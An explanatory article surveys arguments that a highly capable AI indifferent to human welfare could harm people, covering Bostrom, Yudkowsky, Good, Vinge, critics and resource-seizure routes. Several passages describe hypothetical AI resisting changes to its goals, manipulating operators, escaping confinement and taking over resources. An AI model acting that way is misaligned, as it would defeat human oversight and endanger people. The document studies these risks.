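# Harm from Highly Capable AI Systems Whose Goals Are Unrelated to Human Welfare

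## What does it mean for a machine's goals to be unrelated to human welfare?

One of the central concerns of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, is that a very capable machine could harm people without being hostile to them. Such a machine pursues a goal in which human welfare and survival count for nothing. If it is weak, it can do little harm, but if it can outplan everyone who might stop it, people could lose their resources, their say over the future or their lives as a side effect of its work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known examples in 2002 and 2003, and they are now a standard part of the case that AI could cause human extinction. Philosophers and computer scientists still dispute nearly every step of that case.

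### Four kinds of harm

A machine could harm people because harm is its aim. AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's 1967 short story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, keeps the last five humans alive to torture them.

A machine could also harm people because somebody who controls it wants the harm, which writers on AI call misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives the example of operators who set up a totalitarian dictatorship using an AI system that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task. They could do this only if the system reliably acted on their wishes, so some techniques that make AI systems more obedient may raise the risk of misuse.

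Much of the harm that machines do comes from incompetence. A self-driving car that fails to detect a cyclist at dusk has an acceptable goal but lacks the skill to reach it safely. Better sensors and more training make such accidents rarer.

The remaining case is a machine that competently pursues something other than human welfare. In *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways humanity might end, Bostrom (2002) imagined people asking a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. It has no ill will toward that person, and it hasn't misunderstood the task, since more computing hardware does help with a hard problem. Bostrom blamed its makers, who mistakenly made a subgoal the machine's supreme goal. They wanted the answer for the sake of other things, but they built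 a machine that valued only the answer. More skill would only make this outcome worse, whereas it would have saved the cyclist.

A year later, Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added the now-famous example of a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. Its programmers meant well but made a big mistake in designing its goals. It converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom picked paperclips because they are arbitrary, and another product, such as staples, would illustrate the same point.

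### The terms

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. In the 2002 story, the solution to the problem is the final goal and the computing hardware is an instrumental one. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as resources and continued operation, are useful for very many final goals.

An indifferent system's final goals give no weight, for or against, to human welfare. People can still matter to it as a means to those goals. For example, an AI that makes paperclips and relies on human miners has a reason to keep them fed, but only while it depends on them.

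A misaligned system has goals that differ from those its developers intended. An indifferent system is misaligned, since it is fair to assume that no developer intends to build a powerful machine with no regard for anyone. A system is also misaligned if it cares about people but refuses to let them take any risks, or if it treats people better than the tyrant who commissioned it intended.

A goal can mention people and still be unrelated to their welfare. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) retells a fable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading writer on the dangers of AI, about a machine whose makers tell it to maximise human happiness. Because happy people smile, the machine measures happiness by the number of smiling faces, and it fills the universe with tiny smileys. Its makers wanted to improve human welfare, but the machine's goal is only to increase the number of smiley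 shapes.

Superintelligence means a system that far surpasses people in nearly every kind of thinking and planning. Bostrom's 2003 definition includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, but doesn't require consciousness. It excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was clever in only one narrow domain, and corporations, which Bostrom considered too loosely integrated to count as intellects and worse than single humans at many things.

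### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, and here it means that a mind's level of intelligence does not determine its goal. Many people doubt that anything as clever as the smiley and paperclip machines would do anything so stupid. They are assuming, contrary to the thesis, that sensible goals come with intelligence.

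The argument starts from what intelligence means here. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, offers a simple picture of that skill. An agent that compares possible actions gives each action *a* an expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is how highly the agent ranks that outcome. The agent then takes the action with the highest total. A more intelligent agent has more accurate probabilities and can search through more actions, including ones that nobody else would think of. Neither improvement touches U. One can swap "paperclips made" for "patients cured", or put a minus sign in front of the whole function, and the same forecasting and the same search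 will serve the new goal equally well.

Bostrom cautioned that a very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Other agents can also give a system reason to change its goals, since one that wants partners to trust it might do better if it honoured contracts for their own sake. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) therefore splits the thesis in two. The strong version holds that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is stable in any given environment, and the paper offers counterexamples to it. The weak version holds that almost every pairing is stable in at least one environment, which the counterexamples do not refute. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower claim than Bostrom's, arguing first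 that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

Bostrom limits the orthogonality thesis to logical possibility in a footnote, so a separate argument has to show which goals real developers will produce with real methods. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of proving that indifferent minds could exist and then proceeding as if such minds were likely. The criticism is fair where it applies. The thesis does remove the hope that intelligence alone will give a system beneficial goals. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) puts it, such goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter."

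### Would great intelligence bring moral insight?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Writers who predict that a superintelligence would escape human control mean general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. When they defend the orthogonality thesis, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find a way to achieve a given goal. But people with general intelligence also think about their goals. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see the pursuit as pointless and stop. Müller and Cannon ask why a far greater intellect could not do the same.

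Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it has every such ability that people have. But it would have to judge any proposed change of goal by its present goal. Bostrom made this point about a friendly machine in 2003, arguing that someone who truly cares about you will not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips will decline to start caring about people instead, because it will foresee that the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

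Müller and Cannon can answer that humans do revise even their deepest aims. Bostrom attributes this to humans having a jumble of competing drives and often no identifiable top goal, so reflection can set one drive against another. Whether advanced AI systems would revise their goals therefore depends largely on whether they have one clear goal or a similar jumble. If they have a jumble, their goals may well shift as they think, though not necessarily toward kindness.

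A more ambitious objection appeals to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If there are moral truths, a superintelligence should be good at finding them. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, another essay from the same forum, relies on moral realism, which its author considers about 85% likely to be true.

The classic reply comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. A swindler who preys on lonely people may understand loneliness better than their friends do, and use that understanding to defraud them. Similarly, a machine could know everything about what is good for people and use that knowledge only to predict what they will do.

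Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent on their own, the agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday. The man may be deeply irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability is what makes a machine powerful.

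Moral insight would protect people only if moral truths existed, the machine found them, they motivated it to act, and they favoured our survival. The 85% figure covers only the first condition. Müller and Cannon themselves mention the possibility that ending the human species is the most ethical course. None of this shows that an intelligent machine would be amoral, but it leaves little reason to count on it being moral.

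Heylighen objects to the thesis on different grounds. In an open environment, the possible consequences of an action multiply so fast that no computer could evaluate them all, which he calls the frame problem. He argues that an intelligence needs values to tell what is relevant, so a mind without values could not function. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, avoid the problem in his view because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from the text they learn from. This is a good argument against a perfect maximiser, but a weaker one against a planner that uses rough shortcuts to pursue an odd goal, as many people do. A model may also learn from text what people value without adopting those values.

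### Do machines want anything?

A simpler doubt is that machines have no wants at all. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls that his main argument in an unreleased conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025 was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. By October 2026, Gowers classed his old arguments as "layer-1", meaning ones that occur to people when they first consider an issue and that already have well-known answers.

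*Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* (Cheung, 2026) quotes Gowers, who now uses "want" to mean "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", with no felt urge behind it. A system has a goal in this sense if its actions tend toward the same outcome even when it starts from different places or meets obstacles. A chess program has no feelings about checkmate, but if an opponent blocks one attack, it will soon start another. Anyone who wants to beat the program does well to treat it as trying to win.

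Cheung sets out Gowers's reasoning about extinction as a product of three probabilities:

P(doom) = P(A | K, W) × P(K | W) × P(W).

W stands for AI having wants, K for its wanting to kill us and A for its being able to. Gowers puts P(W) at "basically 100%", partly because of an incident in July 2026 that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That leaves K and A as the factors in dispute. Bostrom's machine that dismantles the solar system never wants anyone dead as an end, so the formula covers it only if K includes killing as a means or a foreseen side effect.

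Heylighen accepts that language models produce work that looks purposeful, but he attributes the purposes to their users. A thirsty animal will travel far to find water because evolution gave it a drive to stay alive. A language model has no such drive, only the goals in its prompts. This is a reason to doubt that a chatbot has a hidden drive to survive. It is less reassuring about the calculator, because the calculator's goal also came from a user's question.

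Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) and Erik J. Larson's essay for Engelsberg Ideas, *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026), both suggest that stories about scheming machines are projection and reveal more about human fears than about AI. Bostrom also worries about projection but draws a different lesson. He cites Yudkowsky's remark about old science-fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have assumed that a giant insect would share their tastes. Someone who expects a machine to have ordinary human decency may be making the same mistake.

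### Where the goals come from

In Bostrom's early stories, programmers write down the machine's goal. Developers of current systems mostly use training instead. In reinforcement learning, a neural network attempts a task, an automatic process scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the many numbers inside the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many repetitions, the network does well. The developers choose the tasks and the scoring rule, but nobody chooses what the network steers toward or can simply read it off the numbers.

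The score shapes the network, but it need not become the network's goal. Suppose a system learns to find its way out of mazes, and in every training maze the exit is behind a green door. A system that seeks exits and one that seeks green doors get the same score. They behave differently only when a green door leads somewhere other than the exit, such as a cupboard. Heylighen's account of evolution contains a close parallel, in which natural selection favours animals that avoid poison and the animals acquire a dislike of bitter berries.

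Training may also leave a system with a collection of habits triggered by different situations, rather than a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take this seriously as an objection to the usual picture of a machine that maximises one thing. They reply that planning is such a flexible way to solve varied tasks that training will tend to build it into the network, and that even habits survive training because they get results. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) go further, considering goal-oriented behaviour very likely in any AI that substantially surpasses people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's reply makes it plausible that a system would steer toward some outcomes, but leaves open which outcomes and how consistently it would pursue them.

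### Degrees of concern

Indifference is one point on a scale. As a rough shorthand, suppose that a system ranks outcomes by

U = G + *w* × H,

where G measures its other goals, H measures human welfare and *w* is the weight it gives to welfare. A negative *w* describes AM, which will give up other things to make people suffer. At zero the system is indifferent, and people affect its choices only through G, as help, as obstacles or as raw material. It may then look friendly for years and dangerous the next day, with no change in its goals. A small positive *w* gives people some claim on it, and a large one makes their welfare a main purpose.

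The step from zero to slightly above it could matter a great deal, because a superintelligence might have so much to give. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that even a tiny share of its beneficence could guarantee somebody a very long and very good life. He also warned that its makers might extend the concern only to themselves, in which case H would count only a few people. Even an H that counts everyone can be wrong about what is good for them. Bostrom calls the result a false utopia, a world that looks desirable in advance but turns out to have permanently lost things that human flourishing requires.

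## How have writers on the singularity and AI risk described the danger?

People feared that machines would displace them long before anyone built a computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins a timeline of such ideas with the English writer Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and called for every machine to be destroyed. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots grow in power and kill everyone on Earth except one man. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning from that year, in which Turing said that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they kept the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments.

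These warnings describe a contest for the top position but not what the machines would do with it. Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands* is closer to the modern worry. Its robots are ordered "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", and they obey so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. The robots do not want to rule, and all the damage comes from a well-meant instruction.

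### Good's docile machine

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, made the argument that most later writers built on. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the first machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

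That condition is hard to satisfy because the machine would have to be docile before it had taught people how to control it. James Barrat, in an extract from *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Gizmodo published, notes that writers who quote Good usually leave the condition out. They also omit the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper, which claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat reports that by 1998 Good suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction".

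Good wrote more directly about the machines' goals in two less famous papers, which Muehlhauser quotes. In 1959 he wrote that an intelligence explosion could lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why an off switch might not help. The machine could recommend its own operators, arrange good pay for them and pick older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should watch the motivation of machines as carefully as that of politicians. He also imagined a society of unconscious machines that continued after human extinction. He valued such a world at zero, which he considered better than the many human societies where most people had lived in misery.

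### A singularity to fear or to join

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the intelligence explosion its popular name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He had noticed that novelists who tried to extrapolate technology kept running into what he called an opaque wall across the future. He used "singularity" for the point at which technology produces minds greater than ours and "our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

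Vinge admired Good's argument but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He did not expect anyone to keep it locked up, either. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every half a minute or so of the masters' time, and would eventually come up with helpful advice that incidentally led to freedom. Vinge also doubted that built-in rules would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

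Vinge counted human extinction among the possible results, though perhaps not the scariest. He pointed to the ways people treat animals, and imagined minds of human ability doing narrow jobs inside larger machines, with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital. None of this requires malice, but Vinge had no theory of what the greater minds would want, and he ended by calling the new era too different "to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". He hoped at most that humans would become their own successors by raising their intelligence. Even that troubled him, since a mind that kept growing might feel little kinship with the person it had once been.

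In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) predicted the outcome that Vinge had most hoped for. He argued that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He expected people to merge with their technology. By the end of the century, he wrote, the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided brain, and there would be no distinction between human and machine. In 2024, at 76, he still expected to merge with AI, according to The New York Times' *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With A.I.*

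In Kurzweil's picture, people become the machines, so there is no separate party to replace them. This is attractive, but it offers little comfort if somebody builds a superintelligent machine before people have merged with machines. Kurzweil did discuss "unfriendly" AI, and he thought no purely technical safeguard could work against it, because a greater intelligence would always get around a lesser one's measures. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, replied in his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* that this is false if designers make an intelligence that does not want to get around the safeguards. Hibbard treated safety as a question about the machine's goals, whereas Kurzweil and Vinge had been thinking about how to contain it.

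### How indifference replaced rebellion

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) for the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, he complained that futurists gave machines human feelings without noticing. Fictional robots resent their masters because their human authors would. People resent low status because their ancestors lived in tribes where status determined who got food and mates. Designers don't have to build this resentment into a machine, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why it would appear by itself, calling the idea of a burning urge to rebel "outright silly".

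Yudkowsky's main example is a punch in the nose. A person who is punched gets angry and hits back without thinking. A young AI, he suggested, might merely conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. If it knew more about people, it might work out that the punch was deliberate and ask the attacker to stop valuing punches. To reinvent retaliation, it would need the concept of an enemy, an understanding that people hit less often when they expect to be hit back, and a reason to think that hitting back was worth the trouble. Humans don't need this reasoning because evolution gave them the impulse to retaliate.

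A machine can be dangerous without being angry. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs a city's traffic and treats congestion as bad in itself, rather than as bad for the people stuck in it. It might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds. He called it "an ordinary, everyday traffic controller" that had never considered that running people over was bad. He also mentioned a machine that turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, a year before Bostrom published his similar story. But Yudkowsky presented this scenario as a sceptic's argument and was fairly hopeful about answering it. He reasoned that everybody who hears the story knows the machine has behaved badly, so an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement might avoid the mistake.

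The phrase that made the idea famous comes from a later book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in which Yudkowsky (2008) wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". He added that you are made of atoms which the AI can use for something else. The passage is about an AI that has gained the power to rearrange matter on a large scale. Such an AI would not need robot armies or blackmail, because it could use the solar system for its own purposes. Earlier in the chapter, he described natural selection in almost the same terms, as a process that isn't friendly, doesn't hate you and won't leave you alone. The comparison makes the idea less exotic, since natural selection already has great power over living things without caring about them.

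Yudkowsky also cited some experimental evidence that people slip into thinking of machines as human. The psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about a supercomputer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When participants retold the stories or answered questions, they tended to treat Uncomp as if it were in one place and did one thing at a time. They did this even more with stories about God, although they said they believed God had no such limits. The study shows that the mistake is common, but not which predictions about AI contain it, so a confident forecast that AI will be indifferent to human welfare still needs its own support.

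In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren* (2008), the computer scientist Anthony Berglas used evolution to explain why a machine would lack human affections, much as Yudkowsky had used it to explain why a machine would lack human resentments. People are mortal, raise children and depend on one another, so natural selection favoured ancestors who could love and cooperate. Software that can copy itself onto new hardware faces none of those conditions, so evolution gives it no direct reason to be friendly to people. If programs do compete for hardware, however, Berglas's argument implies a worse danger than indifference, because selection would favour the programs best at holding on to hardware, which would make them rivals to people.

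In a section of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* titled "Indifference, Not Malice", Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) assigned robot rebellion to science fiction and attributed the danger to competition for scarce resources. They wrote that a superintelligent AI could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and that human survival would become unlikely if using that energy for something else served its goals better. They based this on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's work on the drives that very different systems would share. Caplan (2016), an economist sceptical of the wider argument, accepted its starting point. Replying to Yudkowsky's summary of the case, he readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

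Yudkowsky's 2001 dismissal of AI rebellion now looks weaker than the rest of his argument. He had in mind a mind designed from scratch by programmers, and he conceded that an AI that had read the Internet would have met thousands of hints that humans retaliate. Current language models learn from such writing, including revenge stories and fiction about robot uprisings, so they could imitate resentment without having inherited any. Developers can therefore no longer rule out hostile behaviour solely because AI did not evolve, though this doesn't make the film villain realistic.

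### From friendly AI to alignment

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, regardless of its internal workings. The term spread surprisingly far. According to a January 2013 version of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed his 2008 chapter in the leading AI textbook, including its advice to design friendliness in from the start. But "friendly" sounded whimsical and suggested a warm personality, when Yudkowsky meant a reliably beneficial effect on the world.

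Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a much larger audience, describes the danger mostly in terms of the "control problem", or how to control what a superintelligence would do. It opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help them build nests and look after their young. One sparrow suggests learning how to tame owls before bringing one home. The others think finding an egg will be hard enough and fly off to look for one. The danger is that the flock will have an owl before it knows how to tame one, even if the owl doesn't hate sparrows.

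Russell preferred the term "value alignment", and in *Human Compatible* (2019) he traced the problem to his own field's "standard model" of AI, in which engineers build a machine that pursues a fixed objective and then supply the objective. That objective may be wrong, as it was for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. Russell proposed building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because someone reaching for the switch is evidence that it is doing something wrong.

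The change from "friendly" to "aligned" altered the argument as well as its tone. A machine has to be aligned with somebody's aims, so the new term raises the question of whose, which calling a machine friendly does not. The term also applies to weak systems. A researcher can study why a chatbot flatters its users and call the work alignment research without taking a position on superintelligence, and this helped the subject enter ordinary computer science. But because the word now covers both minor product flaws and machines that could kill everyone, people can easily mistake evidence about the first for evidence about the second.

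### The 2025 book and the autumn of 2026

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for general readers. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the idea that humans dominate the Earth because of their intelligence. They argue that training tends to give a capable system something like wants, which need not match what the training rewarded. For example, evolution rewarded humans for finding energy-rich food, but humans went on to invent sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. They argue that a superintelligence would likewise end up preferring strange things that we cannot predict, and that healthy, happy people are very unlikely to be the best way to get them.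 They also argue that people would lose if it came to a conflict.

The second part is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes its developers' control and eventually causes human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as one way events could go, since nobody can foresee exactly what a much better strategist would do. The third part compares the problem with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where engineers have little chance to fix an error once it appears. It ends by calling for an international halt to the race toward superintelligence.

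Much of this was already in the 2008 chapter, where Yudkowsky contrasted civil engineers, who can state what load a bridge will bear, with alchemists, who mixed substances and hoped for gold. He also warned that researchers might pile up working algorithms until they had an intelligent program they didn't deeply understand. The 2025 book repeats the comparison with alchemy, and by then, with large neural networks, the warning had become a fair description of normal practice. The newer argument no longer assumes that a programmer writes down the wrong goal, but it relies heavily on the analogy between training and evolution. That analogy gives the argument some support but does not settle the question, because developers can watch a system as it trains and correct it, which evolution never could.

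In the autumn of 2026 the argument reached a wider public. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported a surge in public attention to the risk. In November *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion", a phrase Good had introduced sixty-one years earlier, could threaten human survival and that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay's emphasis on escape is closer to the older fear of losing control of AI than to the newer fear of AI that is indifferent to people, perhaps because governments naturally think about who is in charge.

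### Ants, gorillas and aliens

Writers on AI risk often use comparisons with other creatures. The physicist Stephen Hawking wrote that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but will still flood an anthill that lies in the area. Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and Russell calls the worry that humans could end up in a similar position the "gorilla problem". In a 2014 newspaper article, Hawking, two other physicists and Russell asked how people would react if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, and doubted that anyone would reply, "OK, call us when you get here".

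The comparison with ants separates harm from hatred well, but it assumes that people would matter as little to an AI as ants do to an engineer, which is the point in dispute. The comparison with gorillas better illustrates power, because humans shrank the gorillas' forests without needing to be provoked. But gorillas did not design humans, whereas we get to build the machines, which Bostrom called our one advantage. Some humans also spend money and effort on keeping gorillas alive. The comparison with aliens conveys that a mind can be both clever and strange, but real aliens would not have learned to think by reading human books.

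Yudkowsky called the general weakness of such comparisons the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it does not follow that the future will contain enormous cheesecakes, because nobody has shown that the superintelligence would want them. He made the same criticism of people on his own side who conclude that an AI would wipe out humanity because it could, without showing that it would have a motive. The comparisons with ants and gorillas show what a large difference in ability makes possible, but showing what an AI would do with that ability requires an argument about its goals.

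### Is the singularity a religious idea?

Critics have often accused singularity writers of repeating religious prophecy in technical language, and science-fiction readers call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds". In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray grouped Kurzweil with Victorian psychical researchers and the Bolsheviks who preserved Lenin's body, as people who looked to science for an escape from death. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular writing on robotics and AI follows the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and the faithful receive new bodies.

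These critics can point to much religious language in the original texts. Good expected people to construct "the deus ex machina" in their own image. Vinge imagined a universe filled with benevolent gods and closed his essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it passes beyond our comprehension. Kurzweil titled a section "The Singularity as Transcendence", promised readers that their mortality would be in their own hands, and described a reverence for human creativity as the religion of his childhood.

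A resemblance to religion may explain why people like an idea, but it cannot show that the idea is false. Nuclear war also resembles the end of the world in scripture, yet it is a real danger. The comparison with religion also fits an AI indifferent to humans less well than it fits Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, because a paperclip maximiser would not judge people or reward believers. Prophecies also tend to describe what must happen, whereas Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that if the outcome were predetermined, "there would be no point in trying to intervene".

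Gray and Geraci have a stronger case where the writers do treat the future as fixed. Vinge held that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government is in deadly fear of it. His claim rests on a general belief about competition, but states have sometimes held back from useful weapons. Past predictions that gave dates are also a reason for caution. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

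### Are AIs an out-group?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, criticizes the fear of AI on moral grounds. He debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, the year Yudkowsky summed up his position in *What I Think, If Not Why* and described unfriendly AI as the default result of an intelligence explosion. In later writing, including *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson suggests that much of this fear is the ordinary human suspicion of outsiders. He thinks of AIs as something like descendants because they come out of our own culture. Our biological descendants will also have values that we would find strange, just as our distant ancestors would find us strange. Few people think this entitles them to set the values of all future generations, and Hanson thinks it is biased to demand that kind of control only over AIs.

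In *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith found parts of the criticism unconvincing but thought it pointed to something uncomfortable. Yudkowsky and his allies do not object to minds made of silicon, and many would welcome a future full of digital people. In 2001 Yudkowsky looked forward to AIs that would be "friends and drinking companions" once the dangerous period was over. These writers fear a future that contains nothing anyone would value, and they would fear it equally if biological creatures brought it about.

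Carlsmith is uneasy about how far the reasoning extends. If any set of values slightly different from yours leads to disaster once a powerful enough mind pursues it to the limit, then your neighbours would also be dangerous if they gained that much power, since their values differ slightly from yours too. Someone who followed this reasoning without restraint would conclude that they should seize control of the future before someone else does. Carlsmith took this as a reason to value tolerance and the sharing of power, not as proof that the fear of AI is mistaken.

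He is also wary of simple trust. In another essay from the same series, *Gentleness and the Artificial Other*, he recalls Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaska's grizzly bears and considered them friends. In 2003 a bear killed Treadwell and his partner, Amie Huguenard. Treadwell was right that bears deserve respect, but he misjudged how they would behave.

Hanson's point is strongest against people who object only because the future will be strange, and weaker against the claim that people alive today could die. Descendants normally inherit the world as their parents grow old. If they killed their parents to get it sooner, the fact that values always change would not excuse them.

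## How could a system harm people without wanting to?

An indifferent system can harm people only through some physical route, such as crops failing, the air becoming too hot, or a hospital losing power. Sceptics often ask what that route would be, and they deserve a better answer than that a superintelligence would think of something.

A system could use up resources people need to live, alter the environment as a by-product of its work, remove people because they might get in its way, or neglect people who have come to depend on it. These routes require very different abilities. Neglect requires only that people have trusted the system with too much, but to remove people, the system would have to be able to defeat them.

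### Using what people live on

People need farmland, fresh water, energy and a fairly narrow range of temperatures. An AI system that runs factories and computers also needs land and energy, and more of both would help it achieve very many goals. If nothing makes the system stop, it will keep taking land and energy until people have too little left. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the most likely outcome. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they predict that an AI smarter than humans would consume the Earth for resources and wipe out humanity in the process.

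Soares argues that an indifferent system could mine asteroids and still take the Earth's resources, even though the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system. Living things contain usable energy, and the system would have reason to collect it if doing so yielded more energy than it used, even if far more were available elsewhere. A rich person may still pick up a banknote from the pavement. People could also die if the system moved into space, because surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would leave the Earth dark and frozen.

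This reasoning works for a system that gives people no weight, as long as the last resources are worth more than the effort of taking them. However, the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a system could let that light reach us and lose almost nothing. Even a slight reason to spare people might therefore be enough, depending on what the system would have to give up to spare them.

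A system could begin taking the resources people need just by buying them, outbidding farmers for land and households for electricity. Before it could take everything, it would need an industry that runs without people, with robots that mine ore, build power stations, make computer chips and repair one another. Until then, starving its workforce would stop its own work. It would also have to keep what it took, since governments can confiscate property and hungry people would ignore its legal ownership. It could therefore take everything only if it had already become more powerful than any government.

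### Heating the Earth as a by-product

A system could make the Earth uninhabitable through waste heat, without taking anything that people use. Nearly all the energy machines consume ends up as heat. If the energy comes from a store such as coal, uranium or the hydrogen in seawater, it adds to the heat the Earth receives from the Sun. The planet then warms until it radiates the extra heat into space.

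Waste heat has a tiny effect at present, and the danger would come from its growth. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts human waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added.

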